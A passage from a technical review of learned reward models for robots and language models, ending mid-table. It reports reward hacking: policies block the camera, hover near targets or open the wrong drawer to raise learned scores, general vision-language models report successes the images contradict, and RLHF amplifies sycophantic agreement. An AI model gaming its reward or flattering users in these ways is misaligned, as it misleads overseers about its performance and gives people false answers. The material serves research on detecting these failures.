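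The benefit shrinks if the networks share their errors. If half the variance of each error is common to all five, the largest error falls only to about 2.1 points. Christiano and colleagues averaged three networks in their Atari experiments, and the agents trained on early labels still played endless volleys in Pong. All three networks had learned from the same clips, which presumably contained too few winning shots, and averaging can't supply a missing part of the reward. (Other methods use the disagreement between such networks as a measure of uncertainty instead of averaging it away.)

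McKinney and colleagues also describe a task in which more practice did not significantly reduce the performance of new policies. In a 10-by-10 grid, the agent starts in one bottom corner and earns 10 points for reaching the other. New policies did slightly better than the first agents, although the learned reward drifted away from the true reward after 400,000 steps. The researchers measured this drift with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple task, the first agent either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, so that a new agent can only match it, or explores too little for reward learning to work at all. A reward model can therefore have large errors that don't matter for the policy.

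### What a low training error guarantees

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied when a small average error in the reward model ensures a good policy, and presented their answer at the machine-learning conference ICML. Let $D$ be the distribution of states and actions in the reward model's training data, and let the error be the average gap between learned and true reward under $D$, as a fraction of the true reward's range. A policy's *regret* is 0 if it is as good as possible under the true reward and 1 if it is as bad as possible. $D$ is *safe* for an error $\epsilon$ and a regret $L$ if, for every reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$, any policy that is optimal under that model has a regret below $L$.

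There is a positive result. If the data include every possible state and action with some probability, a small enough error does guarantee a good policy. A sufficient condition is

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{range}\,J_R}{\mathrm{range}\,R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, $\mathrm{range}\,R$ is the range of the true reward, and $\mathrm{range}\,J_R$ is the gap in total discounted reward between the best and the worst policy. The trouble is the minimum of $D$, the probability of the rarest state and action. In a task with a million combinations it is at most one in a million. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the permitted error is then at most about 0.00000007 of the reward range. The bound is nearly tight, so a better proof would not relax it much.

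The negative result has a short proof. Suppose the states and actions that a bad policy visits make up less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data. A reward model could give the maximum reward to all of them and be exactly right everywhere else. Its error on those states and actions is at most the full reward range, so its average error is less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of that range. But the bad policy collects the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under this reward model. In the two-room grid, if the outside room supplied 1% of the labelled steps, a reward model could be completely wrong there and still have an average error of 1%.

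Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for language models trained with a KL penalty. It holds if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Even with the penalty, at $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of about 2.1 points, or $\beta \ln(10^9)$, is enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to one half. An error of that size on such a rare answer has almost no effect on the training loss.

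The theorems are worst-case results. They show that a reward model can have low error and still be harmful, but not that training is likely to produce one, and the paper notes that neural networks often do better than the worst case. The retraining experiments provide some evidence about how likely this is. Ordinary networks produced such errors in the two-room grid and in three of nine Atari games, though not in every run or every task.

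### Two later retraining tests

Two more recent studies retrained policies on finished rewards with better results. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward function and learn a correction to it. In a traffic simulation, for example, the hand-written reward is the average speed, and cars trained on it block a motorway on-ramp so that no one can merge. In each round, their method compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy and mainly lowers rewards that the comparisons show to be too high.

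In a study that cites McKinney and colleagues, researchers trained new policies from scratch on repaired rewards for traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. The policies performed near-optimally on all three tasks over three random seeds. When training continued beyond the number of steps used during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated. The researchers recommend stopping at that number of steps. Passing a retraining test is thus evidence only for training runs of about the same length.

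The hand-written reward probably helped here. Average speed is a poor goal for traffic, but it gives sensible scores to a new agent's first attempts. In a small gridworld, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance when a random neural network replaced the hand-written reward.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared their safeguard against a baseline with a frozen reward model in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They planted exploits in seven tasks, such as a hidden button that pays a bonus to a robot arm. The reward model learned from early data that were almost free of these exploits, then stayed fixed while the policy continued to train. In five of the seven tasks, including HalfCheetah, the policy matched one trained on the true reward. Freezing helped because a reward model that kept learning from the observed rewards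 would have learned to reward the exploits.

The HalfCheetah result looks like the reverse of McKinney and colleagues' finding. Opryshko and colleagues' reward model, trained on random movement, was good enough to train a skilled runner, whereas McKinney and colleagues' model, trained mostly on skilled running, failed to train beginners. The direction of generalisation may explain part of the difference. The true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a linear function of the reward model's inputs, so a network that has learned from slow movements that faster is better may extend the rule to fast ones. But the two set-ups differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. Opryshko and colleagues gave their reward model the numerical reward of every step, which carries far more information than comparisons. Their policies also started from parameters already trained on the same random movement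 rather than from scratch.

The failures in this study came from gaps in the early data. In the gridworld *Absent Supervisor*, the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell. A supervisor was always present while the reward model trained, but was later absent half the time. Nine of ten policies then did worse than the worst policy trained on the true reward. In Ant, a four-legged runner, one of ten policies pushed its predicted reward far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. This barely showed in the average over ten runs, which is a reason to retrain several times and look at each run.

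### How far the repairs go

Of the repairs, labelling throughout training has the strongest evidence. In both Atari studies it prevented or corrected failures that occurred when labelling stopped, at least for the agent in training. But Ibarz and colleagues labelled throughout their original agents' training, and the finished reward models still failed in three games when new agents trained on them. Anyone training a new agent would therefore have to resume labelling. That is practical for a game, since 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. It is less practical where judging an output takes minutes instead of seconds.

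Continued labelling also can't correct errors in the labels themselves. Human annotators in Pong and Breakout prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotators penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

Demonstrations help the policy get past the stage when its behaviour is least informative. With comparisons alone, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because random play almost never reaches anything worth comparing. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, improved results significantly. Ibarz and colleagues also labelled 1,000 pairs of clips automatically, marking the expert's clip as better than one from early in training. This helped in the three games where exploration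 is hard, but it worsened results in Breakout, where the demonstrator had missed the best strategy. The reward models that failed when frozen came from training that included demonstrations, so demonstrations did not make the finished models safe to reuse.

The evidence for keeping early behaviour in the data is less direct. The explanation of the HalfCheetah results implies that it should be kept, and experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give some support. Their results were about as good when they replaced their reference policy with a randomly initialised one, so that every comparison included untrained behaviour. They conclude that the reference policy's coverage matters more than its skill.

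Keeping every old comparison is not enough, however. Ibarz and colleagues did so, and three of their reward models still failed. Their earliest clips came from a policy that already imitated an expert, so the data contained little truly random play. The choice of pairs also matters. Comparing a stumble with a sprint shows that the stumble is worse, but to train a new agent, the reward model must also rank one stumble against another, and only comparisons between clumsy clips provide that information directly.

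Adding more early clips would not fill every gap in the training data either. Fluri and colleagues show that if a task has at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies that visit entirely separate states and actions, no data distribution is safe for that $\epsilon$. With 100 such policies, the states and actions visited by at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less, whatever the developers choose to label. Early clips can cover the clumsy behaviour that every new agent goes through, but not all the exploits an agent might find later.

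## Robots that begin with random movement

McKinney and colleagues' simulated runners did worst when the reward model had learned mostly from skilled running. Robots that learn from camera images face a similar problem. Their reward models learn largely from videos of robots completing tasks, often under human control, but a robot that starts from random parameters waves its arm about, bumps into things and rarely touches the right object. Public archives hold many examples of success and few of failure, so researchers have tried to create examples of failure from the successful ones.

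### From video to a progress score

A visual reward model takes video frames and an instruction such as "open the drawer", and outputs a number for how much of the task the robot has completed. The model in *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses two existing networks to convert the frames and the instruction into lists of numbers, and a small new network to turn these into a score between 0 and 1 for every frame.

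Nobody has to label the frames by hand, because the clock supplies the labels. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the target $t/T$, so the halfway frame gets 0.5. The model also trains on videos paired with the instruction for some other task, where the target is zero throughout. Training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2,$$

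where $o_{1:t}$ are the frames up to time $t$, $z$ is the instruction and $R$ is the predicted progress.

In successful videos the target always rises. A model could fit them very well by only counting frames, and it would then reward a flailing robot as much as a competent one. The mismatched videos don't prevent this, because a robot flailing in front of the right drawer still matches the instruction in most visible respects. Such data contains no examples of a robot making no progress or losing progress it had made.

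### Running a success backwards

ReWiND addresses this by playing part of a successful video in reverse. If the video stops just as the gripper closes on a cup and then runs backwards, the robot appears to reach for the cup, fumble it and retreat. The program picks a random frame $i$, discards everything after it, and appends the $k$ frames before it in reverse order. The target for the $t$-th appended frame is $(i-t)/T$. In a 16-frame video cut at frame 10 with four frames rewound, the target rises to 0.63 and then falls to 0.38, which a model that only counts frames can't fit. Zhang and colleagues rewound about 80% of their training videos, and in a tenth of these they reversed only the last three frames, to imitate near misses.

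To test the scores on real attempts, the researchers trained policies from scratch in Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They saved videos of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 tasks that the reward model had not seen, then checked whether it ranked the three kinds in the right order. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. The best competing reward model reached 0.47.

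The correlation also fell when other training data was removed, to 0.62 without extra wordings of the instructions and to 0.18 without the 100 demonstrations recorded in Meta-World itself, even though the model still had about 356,000 videos of other robots. Another variant was given every frame's position in the video, which makes it easy to estimate progress by counting frames. A test on successful demonstrations alone would have favored this variant, because it tracked progress in unseen ones better than the standard version (0.85 against 0.79), but it ranked the attempts worse (0.71).

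Policies trained on ReWiND's scores also learned well, reaching a 79% success rate on eight new Meta-World tasks, about twice that of the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training with ReWiND raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while training with the competing model raised it from 8% to 10%. These comparisons are between whole reward models. The test that isolated rewinding measured rankings rather than policy learning, so it is uncertain how much of the gain in learning comes from rewinding.

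ReWiND's policies did not start from random movement either, because they had already trained on the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also chose Meta-World tasks on which the first attempts looked reasonable. The policies received a bonus whenever the robot finished the task, which a human supervisor signaled on the real robot. Training with the bonus alone achieved almost nothing, so the progress scores clearly helped, but the experiments did not test whether those scores alone could train a policy that starts from random movement.

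### Random actions and a random start

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) removed both aids. Its reward model is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. At each step it receives the instruction, the first frame, the latest frames and its previous score. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, then a progress score between −100 and 100, which becomes the reward after clipping and scaling.

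The training failures came from two methods. In a kitchen simulator, a program replayed expert demonstrations and inserted bursts of random actions at chosen moments. After a burst, the episode either ended or returned to the expert's path, so the examples included recoveries as well as failures. The bursts were spread over the whole task. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, each of seven stages, from failing to approach the object to putting it down, had about a seventh of the examples. Because the simulator tracks the position of every object, the progress labels could be based on two distances, gripper to object and object to goal, instead of on elapsed time.

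Random actions cannot be inserted into a recording of a real robot, so Schroeder and colleagues reversed short segments of the real videos, much as ReWiND does, and labelled the reversed frames with decreasing progress.

They then trained new policies on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot arm. Each policy started with random actions and received no demonstrations, no success signal and no reward except the model's score. A task counted as solved if the policy succeeded in at least half of its test episodes:

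| Reward model | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| SOLE-R1 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 7 |
| Gemini (best result) | 5 |

Reward models built for robots did no better than GPT-5 and the Gemini models, which are general-purpose systems from 2025 by OpenAI and Google. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded a 40% success rate on four Meta-World tasks and stayed near zero elsewhere. ReWiND's result suggests that its own earlier policies had depended heavily on pre-training and the success bonus.

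Two details qualify the count of 24. An episode counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, so briefly lifting a can was enough. SOLE-R1's training data also included opening drawers and picking things up in the kitchen simulator, so some of the test tasks were familiar skills with new scenes, cameras and robots. Others, such as sliding a puck into a net, were less like the training data.

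### Exploited signals and weak signals

McKinney and colleagues' results did not show whether their runners had lacked guidance or exploited an error. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing the final policy's highest progress score with its highest true reward, averaged over episodes.

If predicted success is high but true success is low, the policy has exploited an error in the reward model. Most failures under GPT-5 and the Gemini models were of this kind. These models sometimes scored a blocked view as a lifted object, or a gripper near an object as a grasp, and the policies learned to produce such views. Most of SOLE-R1's failures had low predicted and true success, which means the signal was too weak to learn from. The robot hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle, and the score stayed low but didn't guide it towards better behaviour.

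A manual review of 100 rollouts found errors that match this split. The table gives the main error in failed rollouts:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on an appearance typical of success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
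| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

A hundred rollouts is a small sample for this many categories, but the difference in false reports of success is large.

On a real robot, there is often no true reward to check the predicted score against. If a weak signal keeps that score low, an engineer can at least see that training has failed, whereas an exploited score looks like success. But when SOLE-R1 is uncertain whether the gripper holds an object, it tends to give a low score, and Schroeder and colleagues note that this can withhold reward from near misses that the policy needs as intermediate steps.

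They also removed parts of the reward model's training, retrained it and repeated the policy training. Removing the random-action failures, while keeping the reversed clips, substantially increased the number of exploited failures. Policies raised their scores by hovering near the target, lining up with it or blocking the camera's view of a failure. Removing the written explanations mainly weakened the signal. The scores became flatter and noisier, with long plateaus, and barely changed when the fingers closed on an object. Removing general training in spatial reasoning also increased exploitation.

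The result for random-action failures is the best evidence here that realistic failures matter. It is to be expected, since a reversed clip contains only frames from the successful video. The clip can teach a model that progress sometimes falls, but it can't show a gripper closed on air beside the handle, because the expert never did that. Random actions produce such states, and the simulator labels them correctly.

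A reward model's accuracy can also change as the policy improves. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a progress model on the order of frames in demonstrations, froze it, and compared its scores with a simulator's signals. Its AUROC rose from 0.874 on rollouts of the starting policy to 0.950 on rollouts of the policy after reinforcement learning, and the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 80% to 93%. Part of the gain may come from easier examples, because the later rollouts contained more successes, which resemble the training videos. Even the starting policy, on which the model was less accurate, succeeded in 56% of episodes, and a randomly moving robot would be much further from the demonstrations.

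### RoboReward: a new instruction for an old video

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, create examples of failure without changing the robot's actions. Their reward model scores each episode once, at the end, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose this scale after experiments in simulation, where policies learned faster when the learned reward measured progress than when it only indicated success or failure. A five-point scale worked about as well as a continuous one and is easier for people to apply consistently. In the same simulations, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

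Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, an archive of about a million robot demonstrations, all successful. Two methods turn these into examples of partial progress or failure. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, a language model might generate "place pepper in the shelf", which the robot partly does, or "clean the pot on the stove", which it doesn't begin to do. The second keeps the instruction and cuts the video off early. Another model then checks each example against the scoring rules and discards doubtful ones. Lee and colleagues also added natural failures from RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts that people had scored.

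The benchmark built from this material has 2,831 episodes, each checked by a person, and covers 14 types of robot. Models are judged by the average distance between their predicted scores and the correct ones. RoboReward 8B was the most accurate of 22 models, with an average error of 0.67 points, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69, GPT-5 at 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 at 0.91. The test somewhat favored RoboReward 8B, because the same procedure generated most of the failures in both its training data and the test. On RoboArena's natural attempts, its error was 0.77, against 0.85 for the model it was fine-tuned from, so fine-tuning still helped there, but less.

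RoboReward's scores also change less with wording than those of general models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* tested models on the same videos after rewriting the instructions from actions into goals. RoboReward 8B gave the same video both a failing and a passing score in 11% of cases, compared with 56% for Llama 4 Scout, a general model from Meta.

In a test on a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues trained a policy with three sources of reward and measured its success over 20 trials per task:

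| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model made for reasoning about robots, scored some rollouts of the drawer task too high and others too low. It gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the gripper missed the handle and collapsed to the right of it, leaving the drawer closed. It gave 2 out of 5 to another in which the robot pulled the drawer open. An algorithm that learned from just these two episodes would make the failure more likely and the success less likely.

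When the researchers asked the model to describe the videos, it correctly identified the drawer, the handle and the surrounding objects. But it described the failed attempt as if the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had dragged the box, while its description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp". Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers a typical sequence of events from partial evidence instead of following what happens. In a third rollout, the toy monkey hung in the air above the towel, and the model again gave 5 out of 5.

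RoboReward's good results on the arm and its poor ones in the SOLE-R1 experiments are compatible. The arm's policy had trained on demonstrations, so it sometimes succeeded and its failures probably looked like clumsy versions of the task. A randomly moving robot earns a 1 in nearly every episode, and a single score at the end can't show which of two hopeless episodes was slightly better. (A different set-up also gave a poor result: in *Large Reward Models*, where the algorithm requested a score every ten steps, training on RoboReward lowered a policy's success rate slightly, from 55.6% to 53.4%, in a single training run.)

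### What synthetic failures still miss

In every video that RoboReward relabels or shortens to create a failure example, a competent robot is doing something sensible. The video counts as a failure only because the instruction asks for something else or the recording stops too soon. Fumbled grasps and collisions appear only in the natural RoboArena attempts.

In an ablation with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, adding the synthetic failures cut the average error on the whole benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85 points. It made almost no difference on RoboArena's natural attempts, where the error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them. Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from one type of robot are too narrow and that the synthetic ones supply breadth. But the failures in the rest of the benchmark are also synthetic, so the result could also mean that synthetic failures mainly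 teach a model to recognise synthetic failures. Both versions of the model had trained on RoboArena. Training without it and testing on it would help to separate the two explanations.

Later generators imitate physical failures more closely. *DenseReward* (2026) simulates collisions, missed grasps, dropped objects and jittery motion, and gives each its own reward curve. For a missed grasp, the reward rises until the gripper closes on nothing, then decays. If the robot recovers from a collision, the reward dips and climbs again. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) replays a successful real demonstration in simulation and disturbs it at different stages. It keeps a failure only if two simulators produce the same labels and the objects come to rest. This filter makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably removes failures that depend on delicate contact, where simulators' results tend to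 differ.

Another approach is to reuse recorded failures. *FailureGen* (2026) takes the motion from a real failure, transfers it to a scene where the robot had succeeded, and has a video model generate the outcome. In a preliminary test, a failure detector trained on real and generated videos found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for one trained on real videos alone. Average precision rose from 0.41 to only 0.51. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) collects 124,354 robot trajectories with varied failures, 29,500 of them labeled with what went wrong and when. On five tasks, policies trained with a reward model that used these labels did better than policies rewarded only for task completion.

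More failures of the same sort may not help with every error. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than a misplaced one. A drop is visible in the motion itself, while a smooth placement in the wrong spot, like the opening of a wrong drawer, looks like success unless the model checks it against the instruction. The survey also describes a model trained on executions with failures, setbacks and recoveries, which detected falling progress better than the other specialised single-camera models but still missed most cases in which the robot undid earlier progress.

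Another limit of all these generators is that they produce their failures before the policy starts training, so the failures only by luck include an exploit that the policy finds later. The position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) adds that simulators model complex dynamics and rare events poorly, and argues that synthetic failures should complement real ones, not replace them. It proposes a loop in which failures from deployed robots improve the simulators, the simulators generate richer failures from these real ones, and the reward model trains on the results before the next deployment exposes new failures.

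## The robot that opened the wrong drawer

In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, the policies that exploited errors in GPT-5's or Gemini's scores mostly failed at the task, so measuring true success would have revealed the problem. But a policy can also exploit a reward model's errors while improving at the task. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. With rewards from a learned reward model, the arm opened the middle drawer more often, but it also mistakenly opened the upper drawer more often. The reward model separated successes from failures well and the success rate rose during training, so neither of the two checks developers usually rely on revealed the problem.

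### How Robometer learns to score

The main experiments used Robometer, a reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced in *Robometer* (2026). It builds on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and was trained on over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of human hands. Many of the recordings show failed attempts, where elapsed time can't be used to label progress. Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons, in which it is given two videos and one instruction and predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

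Each pair contrasts a success with a failure at the same task, a success with a partly reversed copy of itself, or videos of two different tasks. As in ReWiND, a video paired with another task's instruction has a progress target of zero. The trained model estimates both progress and the probability of success at every frame. On videos from scenes outside the training data, comparisons and failure data together raised its rank correlation with the true order of failed, partial and successful attempts from 0.31 to 0.64.

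On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised a policy's success on one task from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward reached 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Most of the failures in RoboReward's training data are relabelled or shortened successes. The pairs of different tasks may not fully protect Robometer from the same error, because two tasks drawn from a million recordings will usually involve different objects in different rooms. A model can reject a video of a cup when the instruction mentions a drawer without learning to tell one drawer from another.

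Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found in *TOPReward* that Robometer's scores depend only weakly on the instruction. They scored each finished video under every candidate instruction and rescaled the scores to sum to one. The correct instruction received an average of 0.149 of the total under Robometer and 0.420 under their own method, compared with 0.05 by chance. Robometer did best in Liang and colleagues' version of the test, which used other videos, so each team's test favours its own model.

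### Success and wrong-drawer failures rise together

Luo and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of arm movements by refining random numbers over several steps. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. In 17.2% of 512 test episodes, it opened the middle drawer by the required 54 mm. In another 14.1%, it failed to do this and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. Both figures come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions.

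Each training run lasted 40 rounds of 126 episodes. Robometer received eight frames of an episode, and its success probability at the last frame was the reward. In the control runs the reward was the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer opened as a fraction of 54 mm. The table gives the changes on the same 512 test episodes, in percentage points:

| Reward during training | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
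|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points on either side, so the 1.6 points under the completion signal may be due to chance. All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes, and three more runs on a second machine did the same. Any threshold from 5 to 40 mm gave a similar result to the 20 mm threshold used here.

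The published recipe in the third row sets the reward at each step to Robometer's progress estimate minus a fixed penalty, and ends the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, this stopping rule would have ended 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes. It would also have ended the failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes, so the policy would have avoided the penalties for the remaining steps.

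In a second set of runs, with a different starting policy and cabinet layout, training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after training. Over five runs, 302 episodes changed from another kind of failure to success, 189 changed from another kind of failure to opening the wrong drawer, and only 45 changed from success to opening the wrong drawer. So training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

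The effect carried over to a physical robot. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a Franka arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. The starting policy had 120 trials, and three policies per reward had 40 trials each:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
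| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 95% interval for the 14-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero. The gap in success rates is too small to distinguish from chance. Anyone who recorded only successes would have judged the two groups of policies about equally good.

### Which outcomes grow

The theory of the KL penalty accounts for this pattern. The best policy under the penalty is $\pi^* = \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret $\pi_0$ as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. To check that $\pi^*$ is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta(\log \pi^* - \log \pi_0 + \log Z)$. Substituting this into the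 penalised objective cancels $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Luo and colleagues sum the rollouts' probabilities under $\pi^*$ for each kind of outcome. If outcome $c$ had share $p_0(c)$ before training, its new share is

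$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over rollouts with outcome } c}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over all rollouts}}.$$

Under weak optimisation, when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in score, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula becomes

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean score and $\bar r$ the mean over all rollouts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score exceeds the overall mean. It doesn't have to outscore success.

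An invented example with numbers close to the drawer task shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 17% of rollouts succeed and score 0.80, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.75, and 69% fail in some other way and score 0.20. The mean score is 0.38. With $\beta = 0.5$ the three weights are $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, $e^{1.5} = 4.48$ and $e^{0.4} = 1.49$. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.84, 0.63 and 1.03, and dividing by their sum, 2.50, gives the new shares. The table adds two smaller values of $\beta$, which mean stronger optimisation:

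| Outcome | Score | Before | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 17% | 34% | 66% | 94% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.75 | 14% | 25% | 33% | 6% |
| Other failure | 0.20 | 69% | 41% | 1% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common as other failures become rarer. Once those other failures have almost gone, one can grow only if the other shrinks, and successes grow because they score 0.05 points higher. If the two scores were swapped, success would fall to 9% at $\beta = 0.02$. Something similar happened in a separate experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of noise and so could concentrate quickly on the best-scoring one. In one run with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

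In the main experiment, the starting policy's successes scored 0.64 on average and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all its rollouts. Luo and colleagues reweighted these rollouts by $e^{r/\beta}$, with $\beta$ chosen to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over all eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. The same calculation was less accurate for a different reward on the second cabinet layout, where it predicted a 33-point rise in success and the measured rise was 16. Reweighting only changes how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while training a network also changes the behaviours themselves.

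Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same rule for chat models that agree with a user's false belief. They sort answers into two kinds, agreeing and correcting, so agreement scores above the average exactly when it scores above correction. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of their test prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher mean score and less common on the rest. With three outcomes, as on the drawer task, a failure can score below success but above the average, and so become more common.

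### Why overall accuracy looked good

On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC for success against all failures was 0.850, meaning that a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, little better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average of the results on the two kinds of failure:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{72}{72+352} = 0.17,$$

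because 72 of the 424 failures opened the wrong drawer. With an AUROC of 0.914 against the other failures, the formula gives $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. If Robometer had recognised the wrong drawer perfectly, the overall figure would have been 0.93. Few developers would reject a reward model for scoring 0.85 instead.

The researchers then rescored recorded episodes under different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", every kind of episode scored close to zero, so Robometer recognises the type of task. But under an instruction to open the top drawer, it still scored episodes that had opened the middle drawer higher than most that had opened the top one, 0.75 against 0.60 on average. RoboReward made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Subtracting the score for the top drawer from the score for the middle one did not correct the problem, as it ranked most wrong-drawer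 failures above successes.

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, and this case is consistent with that, since success rose here too. But even the narrower AUROC, which compares successes only with wrong-drawer failures, predicted the growth of those failures poorly. In the runs that chose among noise sequences, it hardly correlated with the later change in wrong-drawer failures (0.10), while a measure based on the mean-score rule correlated at 0.80. These correlations are rough because only five such drawer runs used Robometer.

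### Stacked cubes: a prediction made before training

The strongest test of the rule used a second task, in which the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lies nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, it largely kept reaching for the same place and so stacked the other cube. The score of a wrong stack should therefore be compared with the score of a correct stack rather than with the scores of all other rollouts.

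Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had used. With a decoy of almost the same red, wrong stacks from the second position averaged 0.67 and correct stacks from the first only 0.55. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the decoy lay in the second position, and not if the target did. In a third set-up the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. Since the policy makes one choice of position for both decoys, the target's position paid better on average, and the prediction was again no increase. Three Robometer runs tested each prediction:

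| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted increase | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
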